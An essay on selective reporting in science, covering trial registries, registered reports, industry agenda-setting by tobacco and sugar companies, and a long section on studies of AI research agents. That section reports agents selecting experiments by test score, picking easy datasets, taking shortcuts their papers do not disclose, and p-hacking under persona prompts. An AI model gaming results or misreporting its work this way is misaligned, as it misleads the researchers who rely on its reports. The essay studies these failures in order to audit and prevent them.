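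The US government opened its trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers registered their trials voluntarily. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and the rate of registration rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 US law, the FDA Amendments Act, made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices and required researchers to post their results, normally within a year of finishing the main measurements. According to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that tracks compliance, the duty to post results took full effect only for trials due after January 2018.

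Many researchers still ignore the requirement to report results. On 30 March, the FDA (2026) sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not completed a quality check. Results were missing for 29.6% of the trials the agency analysed, according to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), though the FDA did not disclose which years it had looked at. We also can't tell from this figure how many of the missing results were disappointing, because some researchers are simply late.

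The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the FDA has been reluctant to impose them. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the government could have collected more than $5 billion but had not done so. The agency refused a campaign group's petition to start fining offenders but agreed to make its warnings public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The problem involves thousands of trials, but as of April 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

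Registration also fails if nobody compares the paper with the plan. The COMPare project, led by the doctor Ben Goldacre, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) found that authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of more than five new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. The team thought that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that needed correcting. It wrote to the journals about all 58, and they published 23 of the letters.

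Some editors thought COMPare was too rigid. Those of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that researchers sometimes choose poor outcomes at the start, so changing them can improve a trial. This is true, but COMPare objected to undeclared changes, and readers can judge a change only if the authors disclose it. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require this disclosure. Their editors and reviewers had access to the information needed to catch the switches but had mostly not used it.

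The most striking evidence that registration works comes from heart disease trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. They believe the main reason is that researchers in the later trials had to name a primary outcome in advance. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and without registration the researchers might have presented that as the main finding.

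This would be a very large effect, but the comparison can't establish it. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so the study has no registered trials from the earlier period to compare with unregistered ones, and anything else that changed around then could also explain the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients improved greatly over these decades, which left new treatments less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, that later trials more often compared a new treatment with an existing one instead of a placebo, because that proportion had hardly changed. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but it can't confidently be credited with all 49 percentage points.

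In political science, registration seems to make only a modest difference. Briggs and colleagues used language models to extract the main findings from about 100,000 articles published since 2010. Among those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null results in their abstracts, while more than 90% highlighted a significant result. Most studies in the field are too small to reliably detect the effects they look for, so if every result were published, many would be null. Briggs and colleagues estimate that a significant result is between ten and a hundred times as likely to enter the literature as a null one. Articles based on registered plans reported null or mixed findings somewhat more often, but the difference was small by comparison. Registration creates a record of the plan, but journal editors can still reject the paper after seeing the result.

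### Accepting a study before the results exist

Registered reports remove the journal's opportunity to do that. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, so reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the journal approves the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and explain any departures. By 2021 more than 300 journals offered this format, though Turner and colleagues regretted that the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

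*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles picked at random. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

Part of that gap may reflect which studies people submit as registered reports. More than half of the 71 were replications, and researchers often replicate a finding because they doubt it. But even among registered reports that tested new hypotheses, only about half found support. Researchers might also choose the format for riskier ideas, since it guarantees publication even if the idea fails. Scheel and colleagues did not assign studies to the two formats at random, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from removing bias and how much from the choice of hypotheses. Sample size is a less likely explanation,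 because registered reports tend to have larger samples, which should make it easier to confirm a true hypothesis.

The 96% rate is hard to believe even without the comparison. The expected share of positive results is t × p + (1 − t) × 0.05, where t is the share of hypotheses that are true and p is the chance that a study detects a true effect. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, their studies would have to detect real effects 96% of the time to reach that rate, and psychology experiments have generally been far too small for that. By contrast, studies that detected 90% of real effects would produce a rate of about 44% if a little under half of the hypotheses were true. The ordinary literature has therefore almost certainly been heavily filtered, however much of that filtering registered reports remove.

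Most other fields have had no test this direct. Briggs and colleagues regard registered reports as the most stringent policy against the filter, and suggest that reforms work better when they act at every stage of research. Ordinary registration had a weak effect in their data, which is consistent with that view but doesn't test it.

Both remedies work only for studies that somebody has decided to carry out. A registry can show that a trial began and that its results are overdue, and a registered report can keep a study from going unpublished because its result is unwelcome. Suppose a doctor wants to know what happens to patients who take an antidepressant for ten years. The doctor can search the registry for a trial that long and demand any missing results. But if no company or university ever proposed such a trial, the registry will have no entry for it, however strictly the FDA enforces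 the law, and no journal will have had a plan to accept.

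## Do AI research agents leave out their failed runs?

Turner and colleagues needed a government archive to count the antidepressant trials that never reached a journal. An AI research agent's failed runs should be easier to count, because the computer it runs on can record everything it does. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined such records for two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can take a research task, run experiments and write a paper about the results.

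The systems might have memorised results on any public dataset, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. A program sees a row of coloured shapes and has to decide whether the row obeys a hidden rule, such as "there are exactly three triangles and the fourth shape is red". The systems could mislead readers by picking easy datasets, training on the test data, reporting whichever of two measures looked better, or running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test score.

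### Picking the winner by its test score

Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train programs on the first part, compare them on the second (the validation data), and use the third (the test data) once, at the end, to estimate how well the winner will do on new examples. A researcher who picks the winner by its test score is choosing partly by luck. Suppose an agent compares ten programs on 1,000 test examples, and all ten are really 85% accurate. If luck affects each score separately, the best of the ten will score about 86.7% on average, and the best of a thousand such programs will score about 88.7%.

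Both systems have a component that selects which finished experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and made sure that the five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. A component that did not use test scores would have kept selecting the same experiments. Each system made 200 selections with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

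| System | Experiment it chose | Original test scores | Inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Test scores clearly influence what both systems report, especially The AI Scientist v2. The percentages probably exaggerate the harm in ordinary use, because a real project will rarely have test scores exactly opposite to its other scores. Developers could remove this bias by hiding the test scores from the component.

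### Easy datasets and undisclosed shortcuts

To test how the systems choose datasets, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets, ranging from very easy to very hard, gave them meaningless names and asked each system to pick four. In one version, the systems also saw the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each dataset. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly without the scores, with 18% in the easiest of five groups, but that share rose to 47% when it could see them. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, with or without the scores. The order was random, so this didn't favour easy datasets, but it isn't a good way to choose.

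Neither system trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues checked this by giving 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so that even a program using the correct rule would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory took similar shortcuts in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. According to its logs, it did so to train faster or try out a prototype. Someone who reran the code would probably have got the same scores, and would have noticed the problem only by comparing the code with the assignment.

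Luo and colleagues also found no sign that either system picked the more flattering of two equally valid measures, though both made odd choices. When one of the measures came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the other came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported something else instead of either measure.

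### Asking an agent for a finding

Those systems used models from 2025 or earlier. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested much newer ones on simulated data in which every true effect was zero. Each agent was asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen before looking at such data would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%.

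The request encourages an agent to search for a significant result, so we can't infer from these rates what happens when someone asks a neutral question. The agents also differed when they analysed real data. Gunsilius and colleagues gave two of them the data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when the data made that analysis look good, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same one every time. In another test, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search for a good result is therefore weak evidence.

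Some agents refuse open requests to p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused when explicitly asked to produce significant results, and called it misconduct. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises two earlier studies as showing that carefully written prompts can still get agents to inflate their estimates, while hinting at a preferred answer has only a modest effect.

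### Opposite conclusions that pass review

Miao and colleagues told agents to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result, and gave them a persona, a short paragraph in the instructions describing what the agent believes. For example, when the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, some agents had a pro-immigration persona and others an anti-immigration one. The other questions were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

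On all four questions, agents with opposing personas drew different conclusions from the same data. Pro-immigration agents tended to find that immigration increases support for the welfare state, while anti-immigration agents tended to find that it reduces support. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

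Because the agents had logged all 100 analyses, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. In the first round the two sides got almost the same results. Their results then diverged as each side tried more of the methods that suited its beliefs. For instance, the pro-immigration agents more often counted newly arriving immigrants, which tended to give positive results. Counting all immigrants living in a country tended to give negative ones. When the agents chose an analysis to report, they favoured results that matched their persona, which widened the gap further.

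An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and failed about as many from one side as from the other. Experts with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of the reports, with three experts per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The experts often disagreed, so their reviews are only moderate evidence that the analyses were sound. Neither the AI reviewer nor the experts could have detected the selection, because they saw a summary of the chosen analysis and nothing about the other 99.

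*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found that a belief alone was enough to shift the results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect in 4,946 runs on three other datasets. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while encouraging the agent to look for supporting evidence made a much larger one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical persona and the one that openly encouraged p-hacking. The two papers may disagree because Miao's agents, in the first study, had to try 100 analyses before they chose, which gave them more opportunities to act on a mild preference.

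Bertran's auditor was also stricter. It read the full transcript of each run and rejected 57% of runs given the p-hacking persona and 23% of those given neutral instructions. But the persona still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed.

### How unusual is the reported analysis?

An ordinary p-value can't reveal this kind of selection, because it treats the analysis as fixed and asks what would happen with new data. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which treats the data as fixed and asks what would happen with a different analysis. To calculate it, we need a large set of reasonable analyses of the same data:

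m = 2 × the smaller of (the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (the share with a result at or above it)

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method reduces a model's rate of deception by six percentage points, with a p-value of 0.001. The developer asks other agents to analyse the same data, and 200 of their analyses pass review. If only four of them show a reduction of six points or more, the share is 0.02 and m is 0.04, so the reported result is unusually favourable. If 70 of them do, m is 0.70 and the result is typical. The p-value is 0.001 in both cases.

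The analyses come from a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap, in which agents with favourable, unfavourable and neutral personas each try many analyses and log them all. A reviewer then discards the flawed ones. For the immigration question this left 4,392 analyses, of which 71% gave a negative estimate. Miao and colleagues then compared the human researchers' reports with this set. If the humans had picked analyses from it at random, 5% of their reports would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, and among the reports with significant results it was 40%.

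That looks like selective reporting, but some of the human analyses may look extreme only because people and agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of them used methods that no agent had tried. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about a stock market fund, and none used a measure of change that is common among human researchers. *AI "Errors"* (2026), which compares AI models with 164 human teams, also reports that the models kept to a narrow set of methods and that their estimates on complex tasks were systematically shifted. Miao and colleagues got similar m-values when they rebuilt the set with a different company's agent, but agents from two companies can miss the same methods.

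A low m-value also doesn't prove that a result is wrong. Suppose 196 of the developer's 200 analyses count only outright lies as deception, while the other four also count half-truths. Those four might be the only ones that define deception correctly.

### Huge denominators and complete logs

People have always been able to search for a convenient analysis, but it used to take a lot of work. In Miao's experiment, an agent needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to try 100 analyses. At that price, $1,000 buys almost 60,000 analyses. On average, about 3,000 of them will be significant at the 5% level even if the true effect is zero. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 on their whole experiment, whereas the human study they modelled it on took about 27 person-years.

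Checking results also takes less work now. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, correctly completed 93.4% of its attempts to reproduce results from 54 published papers. But reproducing a reported analysis doesn't reveal how many others the author tried.

Logs can help an auditor detect this. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 research projects for each of the four problems they had looked for. Half of each set had the problem, in some cases because the researchers had planted it. With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Its detection rate for projects that had reported only their best test results rose from 32% to 67%.

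Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The rarer problems are, the larger the share of flagged projects that are false alarms. If only one project in ten had a problem, that share would be about 78%. The auditor was a Google model from May 2025, and a newer one might do better. But Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may not catch misuse that never shows up in the logs.

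Researchers can also reset an agent and run it again, which they can't do with a human. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct p-values. They rerun the agent many times on random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose it does so on 30% of all subsets, but on 60% of those where the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the one it first reported. The agent is then twice as likely to choose the analysis when the p-value is that low as it is overall, so by Bayes' rule the reported p-value should be doubled. A p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant.

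In their simulations, this correction lowered the false positive rate to nearly 5%. It works without anyone knowing how the agent searches, but the agent has to behave consistently and report accurately which analysis it ran. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had considered themselves, but this didn't work because they had looked at the data before deciding which analyses to count.

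### What a register would have to record

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for any paper that an AI system produces. Authors could still withhold whole projects, since they would submit logs only with a paper. A register of AI experiments, like the registries for clinical trials, could prevent this if each project were registered before its first run.

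The agent must not be able to edit this record. An agent that writes its own log can omit a failed run from the log as easily as from the paper. It would be safer if the system that launches the experiments logged each one when it started and saved its code, data and result. The code matters because it contains choices that the written report leaves out. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) calls these "silent decisions" and describes a tool that finds them by comparing the code with the text. A standard checklist would not be enough because, according to the paper, about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the runs of Bertran and colleagues did not fit the list of categories they had used.

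The register also needs a plan that the agent can't change after seeing the results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) shows this is practical on a large scale. It used AI agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers. For each paper, an agent fixed the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran one, and the agents that prepared the data were not allowed to test the effect of interest. No agent checked its own work, and a public repository documents every step, prompt and script.

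A plan alone is a poor guide to how many analyses were run. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, Claude Code planned about 20 statistical models per run and then ran about 53. OpenAI's agent Codex planned about 19 and ran 18 on average. Human teams ran nearly twice as many as they had planned. Extra analyses can be useful checks, so a register should allow them and record how many were run.

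The count has to include the attempts that an agent abandoned. If an agent starts 40 training runs, stops 35 after an hour because they look unpromising and reports on the other five, the denominator is 40. The register would need rules for what counts as an attempt. A run that crashed because of a typo provides no evidence about the method. Reruns with new random seeds should count even if the method never changes, because an agent that repeats an experiment until the score improves may be selecting a lucky result. It would be simplest to record everything and let readers decide what to exclude.

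A researcher could still search for the desired result before registering the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) addresses this for studies that use a language model to generate or label data, where a researcher can keep adjusting the prompt until that result appears. It suggests registering the study for the next model before its release, because nobody can adjust a prompt to suit a model they can't yet use. The equivalent for alignment research might be to register a safety test before the developer finishes training the model.

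An AI research agent can select favorable experiments without leaving out any failed runs. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets while writing down ideas, before it ran any experiments. Even a complete and honest log of its experiments would include only those datasets. To notice the problem, an auditor would need to see the list of datasets the system could have used.

The people who run the agents can also choose which runs to report. A developer who dislikes a result can reword the instructions, start the agent again in a new account and register only the project that went well. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that nobody does this, since they can replay an agent but not the person who wrote its prompt. An outside auditor who compared the register with the developer's computing bills would probably notice fifty hidden training runs, but fifty hidden agent sessions like those in Miao's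 experiment, each trying 100 analyses, would add only $84 in total.

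## How do sponsors shape what is known by paying for sound studies?

A register can show which experiments a researcher ran but didn't report, but a sponsor can act earlier, by deciding which experiments get money. This is agenda-setting, or choosing which questions people study rather than influencing the answers. A company that pays for research on dangers other than its own product doesn't need anyone to distort a result. Tobacco, sugar and drug companies have all influenced research in this way. They also paid for some biased work, and discouraged or dropped some studies that might have hurt them.

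### Tobacco and the other causes of lung disease

In 1954, the big American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund research that would support their position. The sugar industry had set up a similar body, the Sugar Research Foundation, in 1943. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) point out in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director.

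The tobacco companies promoted research on other causes of lung disease, including asbestos, air pollution, coal smoke and early marriage (O'Connor and Freeborn, *Industrial Distraction*, 2025). The industry's research committee publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who regularly testified in court that asbestos, not smoking, had made patients ill. Asbestos does damage lungs, so repeating a sound study of it would have confirmed the result.

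When people began to worry about second-hand smoke, tobacco companies funded research on indoor air. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, described this work in a talk included in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Most of the projects went through peer review and covered questions such as whether carpets give off harmful gases or whether an office plant improves the air. None of these peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke. A smaller set of projects did, but they bypassed peer review and were used as evidence in court cases.

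Some of the work the tobacco industry sponsored was biased. Bero and a colleague compared reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke and found that the odds of a review calling it harmless were almost 90 times as high if the industry had sponsored the review. A checker could have caught this bias by going back to the original studies.

The US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its research on a less hazardous cigarette. Kearns and colleagues report that the companies used that role to oppose funding for projects that threatened them, such as programmes to help people stop smoking. Someone checking the research results could not have caught this.

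### How a true cause can distract

O'Connor and Freeborn use the term "industrial distraction" for funding and sharing accurate research to draw attention away from a product's harms. Their main example is Coca-Cola, which funded research on exercise and obesity and widely shared other people's research on the subject. Much of this science was good, and a lack of exercise does contribute to obesity.

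They use a small model to show how such research can change the mind of someone who reasons perfectly. The person starts with a probability of 0.6 that sugary drinks cause obesity and 0.4 that inactivity does. The two claims are independent, so either, both or neither could be true. A rise in obesity is likely if at least one is true and unlikely otherwise. The person then learns that obesity has risen.

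| Do sugary drinks cause obesity? | Does inactivity? | Initial probability | Chance of a rise in obesity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| No | No | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

The products add up to 0.656, and the two rows in which sugary drinks cause obesity account for 0.504 of that. By Bayes' rule, the person's belief that sugary drinks cause obesity rises from 0.6 to 0.504 / 0.656 ≈ 0.77.

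Now the person reads convincing research that inactivity causes obesity. Only the first and third rows remain possible, so the belief about sugary drinks falls to 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.128) ≈ 0.63. It falls because inactivity already explains the rise in obesity, which leaves less for sugary drinks to explain. The person is almost back at 0.6, as if the rise in obesity were hardly evidence against sugary drinks.

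The fall depends on either cause being able to produce the rise alone. Suppose each has no effect without the other, so the chance of a rise is 0.9 if both claims are true and 0.1 otherwise. Learning that the inactivity claim is true would then increase the belief about sugary drinks from 0.86 to 0.93. A sponsor that funds research on another cause to distract from its product can therefore strengthen the belief it wants to weaken.

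O'Connor and Freeborn give three answers to the objection that accurate data shouldn't harm anyone, since the person in the example has learned something true about inactivity and drawn the right conclusion from it. First, the company shares accurate research selectively, so people hear too much about the distracting cause and too little about the product. Second, it deliberately picks causes that aren't yet getting public attention, because those are the ones that can shift blame and prevent regulation. Third, companies can also distract people with false claims, and the media often exaggerate true ones.

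The first answer is the most convincing. Suppose the person also reads a study of sugary drinks whose result is five times as likely if the drinks cause obesity as if they don't. Their belief then rises from 0.63 to 0.89, well above where it stood before they heard about inactivity. So research on inactivity does lasting damage only if the research on sugary drinks is missing or doesn't reach the people who need it. The second answer explains why we might blame the company, but a reader could be misled in the same way if researchers happened to prefer studying exercise. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that such accidents occur.

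There is some evidence that food companies' research funding is lopsided. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of the company-sponsored research they examined concerned physical activity, compared with 10% for highly processed foods.

### Sugar and the war on tooth decay

By 1950, the Sugar Research Foundation knew that sugar damaged teeth. Its annual report for that year said its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". In the late 1960s it helped fund work in London on a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme to break up plaque. Makers of chocolate and sweets paid for most of this work.

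Meanwhile, the US National Institute of Dental Research was planning a programme to virtually eliminate tooth decay within ten years. Kearns and colleagues reconstructed the industry's part in it from 319 documents that had belonged to one of the foundation's scientific advisers. In October 1969, the foundation convened a panel on tooth decay that included eight of the nine members of the committee setting the institute's research priorities. The only committee member not on the panel was a scientist whose research had identified sucrose (table sugar) as the worst contributor to one common kind of cavity.

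The foundation then sent the institute a report on research priorities. The institute's 1971 call for researchers to apply for contracts incorporated 78% of that report. The institute had copied or closely paraphrased 110 of the 274 lines describing research priorities.

Some of the research on this list was valuable. Sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth worked well, although the sugar industry favoured them too. The enzyme failed as a mouth rinse in people, but researchers learned this by testing it properly. However, the 1971 call left out a standard test to rank foods by how much decay they cause. Scientists had discussed such a test at a workshop in March 1970, and nobody had argued against developing one, but the institute began work on it only in 1977. Proposals to restrict advertising of harmful foods to children and to ban those foods from schools later failed. Industry lobbying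 was a major reason, but people also commonly blamed the lack of a standard test.

It's harder to show that the industry caused the omission. In September 1969, before the foundation's panel met, one of the institute's scientific directors told the foundation that cutting sugar consumption was not a practical public health measure. The institute's committee discussed its priorities in October, and the foundation submitted its report after that. The institute may simply have agreed with the industry. Kearns and colleagues say it isn't clear why the institute took this view, and acknowledge that their documents come from one trade association and that they couldn't interview the people involved. The motive matters less for judging coverage, though, because someone who verified every result from the 17 contracts the institute awarded after the first call would still not have known which foods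 were worst for teeth.

### The Harvard review and the unfinished rat study

The foundation also paid three Harvard nutrition researchers to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Their review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, did not disclose the payment. According to *In defense of sugar*, the review emphasised the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat. After Kearns and colleagues published the foundation's correspondence in 2016, many news stories presented the review as proof that the sugar industry had shifted the blame to fat.

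The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer objected in 2018 that there was no "sugar conspiracy", or at least none that they could identify. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises their case. The Harvard group had just finished a study finding that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry, which had funded the study, was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry later learned of the findings and paid the group to elaborate on them. Most experts already blamed fat, food companies funded researchers on both sides, and authors did not have to disclose such payments.

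Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that the Harvard researchers had applied a double standard to the evidence about sugar, and that their earlier beliefs did not excuse this. They also denied concluding that the review changed the course of science or policy. Johns and Oppenheimer responded by quoting members of Kearns's team, who had told journalists that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". Johns and Oppenheimer added that nobody had shown that the review would have been different without the sugar industry's money.

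Johns and Oppenheimer seem to be right about that last point. But the sugar industry didn't need to change the Harvard researchers' views. It found scientists who already blamed fat and paid them to write more about it, which would have served its interests even if the review had been entirely fair.

The foundation was less generous to a researcher whose results were inconvenient. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes how it began funding W.F.R. Pover at the University of Birmingham in 1968 to compare ordinary rats with rats raised without gut bacteria. Pover reported that a high-sugar diet sharply lowered triglycerides, a type of fat, in the blood of the germ-free rats. If triglycerides rose once the same rats had acquired gut bacteria, that would suggest that the bacteria help turn sugar into blood fats. An earlier experiment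 had also hinted that sugar raised the activity of an enzyme that other researchers had linked to bladder cancer.

After 27 months, Pover needed about 12 more weeks to finish the study. A foundation executive rated the project's value as "nil", and the foundation did not extend the funding. Kearns and colleagues found no published results. They don't know whether Pover failed to find another funder or finished the work and couldn't publish it. His preliminary findings in rats would not have established that sugar harms people, but they might have led other scientists to look into it.

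### Paying the people who already agree

In 2017, the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner named the sugar industry's approach to the Harvard group "industrial selection". As O'Connor and Freeborn explain, scientists differ in their assumptions, interests and methods, so some will already be getting results that a company likes. The company funds and promotes those scientists, who can then do more research. Nobody has to change their mind or behave dishonestly. The propagandist that Weatherall and colleagues simulated picked among finished results, but a company that selects scientists also changes which results are produced.

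Holman and Bruner describe a historical case involving drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. Companies could fund researchers who judged a drug by its effect on the heartbeat, and the drugs did very well on that measure. The US government later funded a large trial that counted deaths. Patients who took either of two widely used drugs, encainide and flecainide, died more often than those who took a placebo. The earlier studies had been correct about the heartbeat, and repeating them would have confirmed those findings.

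Suppose ten laboratories study such drugs. Five measure heartbeats and five count deaths, and each publishes two studies a year. A company then gives the heartbeat laboratories enough money to triple their output. They now publish 30 studies a year while the others still publish 10, so the share of studies that measure heartbeats rises from 50% to 75%. If a public funder then divides its budget according to how much each laboratory has published, three quarters of the public money will also go to the heartbeat laboratories. Holman and Bruner warn about this effect because central funding often rewards researchers who have already succeeded.

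### Drugs that rarely meet their rivals

Drug trials offer the best evidence that a study can be methodologically sound and still favour its sponsor. A 2017 Cochrane review pooled 75 studies of industry funding, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials were about 30% more likely than other trials to report that the drug worked. Yet Bero, who worked on the review, told the National Academies workshop that the two groups did not differ significantly in their risk of bias from problems such as poor randomisation. She thinks their methods are similar largely because regulators control them.

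Part of the explanation may be that companies leave disappointing trials unpublished, as the makers of antidepressants did. Another part may be the choice of comparator, the treatment given to the control group. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview, which found that in most industry-funded trials the comparator was a placebo, another drug from the same company, or the same drug at a different dose. Suppose three companies each show that their own blood pressure drug beats a placebo. All three findings can be true, but a doctor still doesn't know which drug to prescribe, and the company with the weakest drug has a good reason not to test it against the others.

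Even head-to-head trials can leave out the outcomes patients care about. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. The conclusions favoured the drug under test in 49% of them and the comparator in 15%. All but three trials reported only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, which stand in for outcomes such as heart attacks. About half of the trials disclosed industry funding, so companies were not necessarily responsible for all of these choices of outcome.

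A high success rate does not prove bias either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry alone had funded, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But researchers probably cite successful trials more often, and a company paying for a large trial will try to pick a drug that works.

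### What research on sponsorship can show

Bero and colleagues have also reviewed 36 studies of how sponsors influence research agendas in several industries. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and found that companies tend to favour work on things they can sell. For example, food companies were more likely to fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product, than on whole diets. Seven studies used internal company documents, and ten drew on researchers' accounts of their experiences.

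A comparison of topics can't show that the money changed anyone's plans, because a company may have paid people who would have studied the same topic anyway. It also counts only studies that somebody carried out, so it can't identify the ones that would have existed without the sponsor. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that researchers who answer a survey may not notice an influence on their own choices. It also notes that studies disagree about whether commercial ties have skewed universities' research at all.

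Internal documents are the best evidence of intent, but outsiders rarely see them. According to *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, we can examine how the tobacco industry did this only because millions of pages of its documents became public. It is hard to say how typical tobacco and sugar were, because historians write about the industries whose papers they can read.

### AI companies as sponsors and hosts

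AI companies fund much of the research on whether their own models are safe, and do a lot of it themselves. They have an obvious reason to prefer some questions to others. Research on how to make a powerful model safer lets a company keep selling it, whereas research on whether anyone should build such a model yet might not. The sugar industry similarly looked for ways to prevent tooth decay that didn't require people to eat less sugar. Fluoride and sealants did prevent decay, so the comparison should not discredit the AI research.

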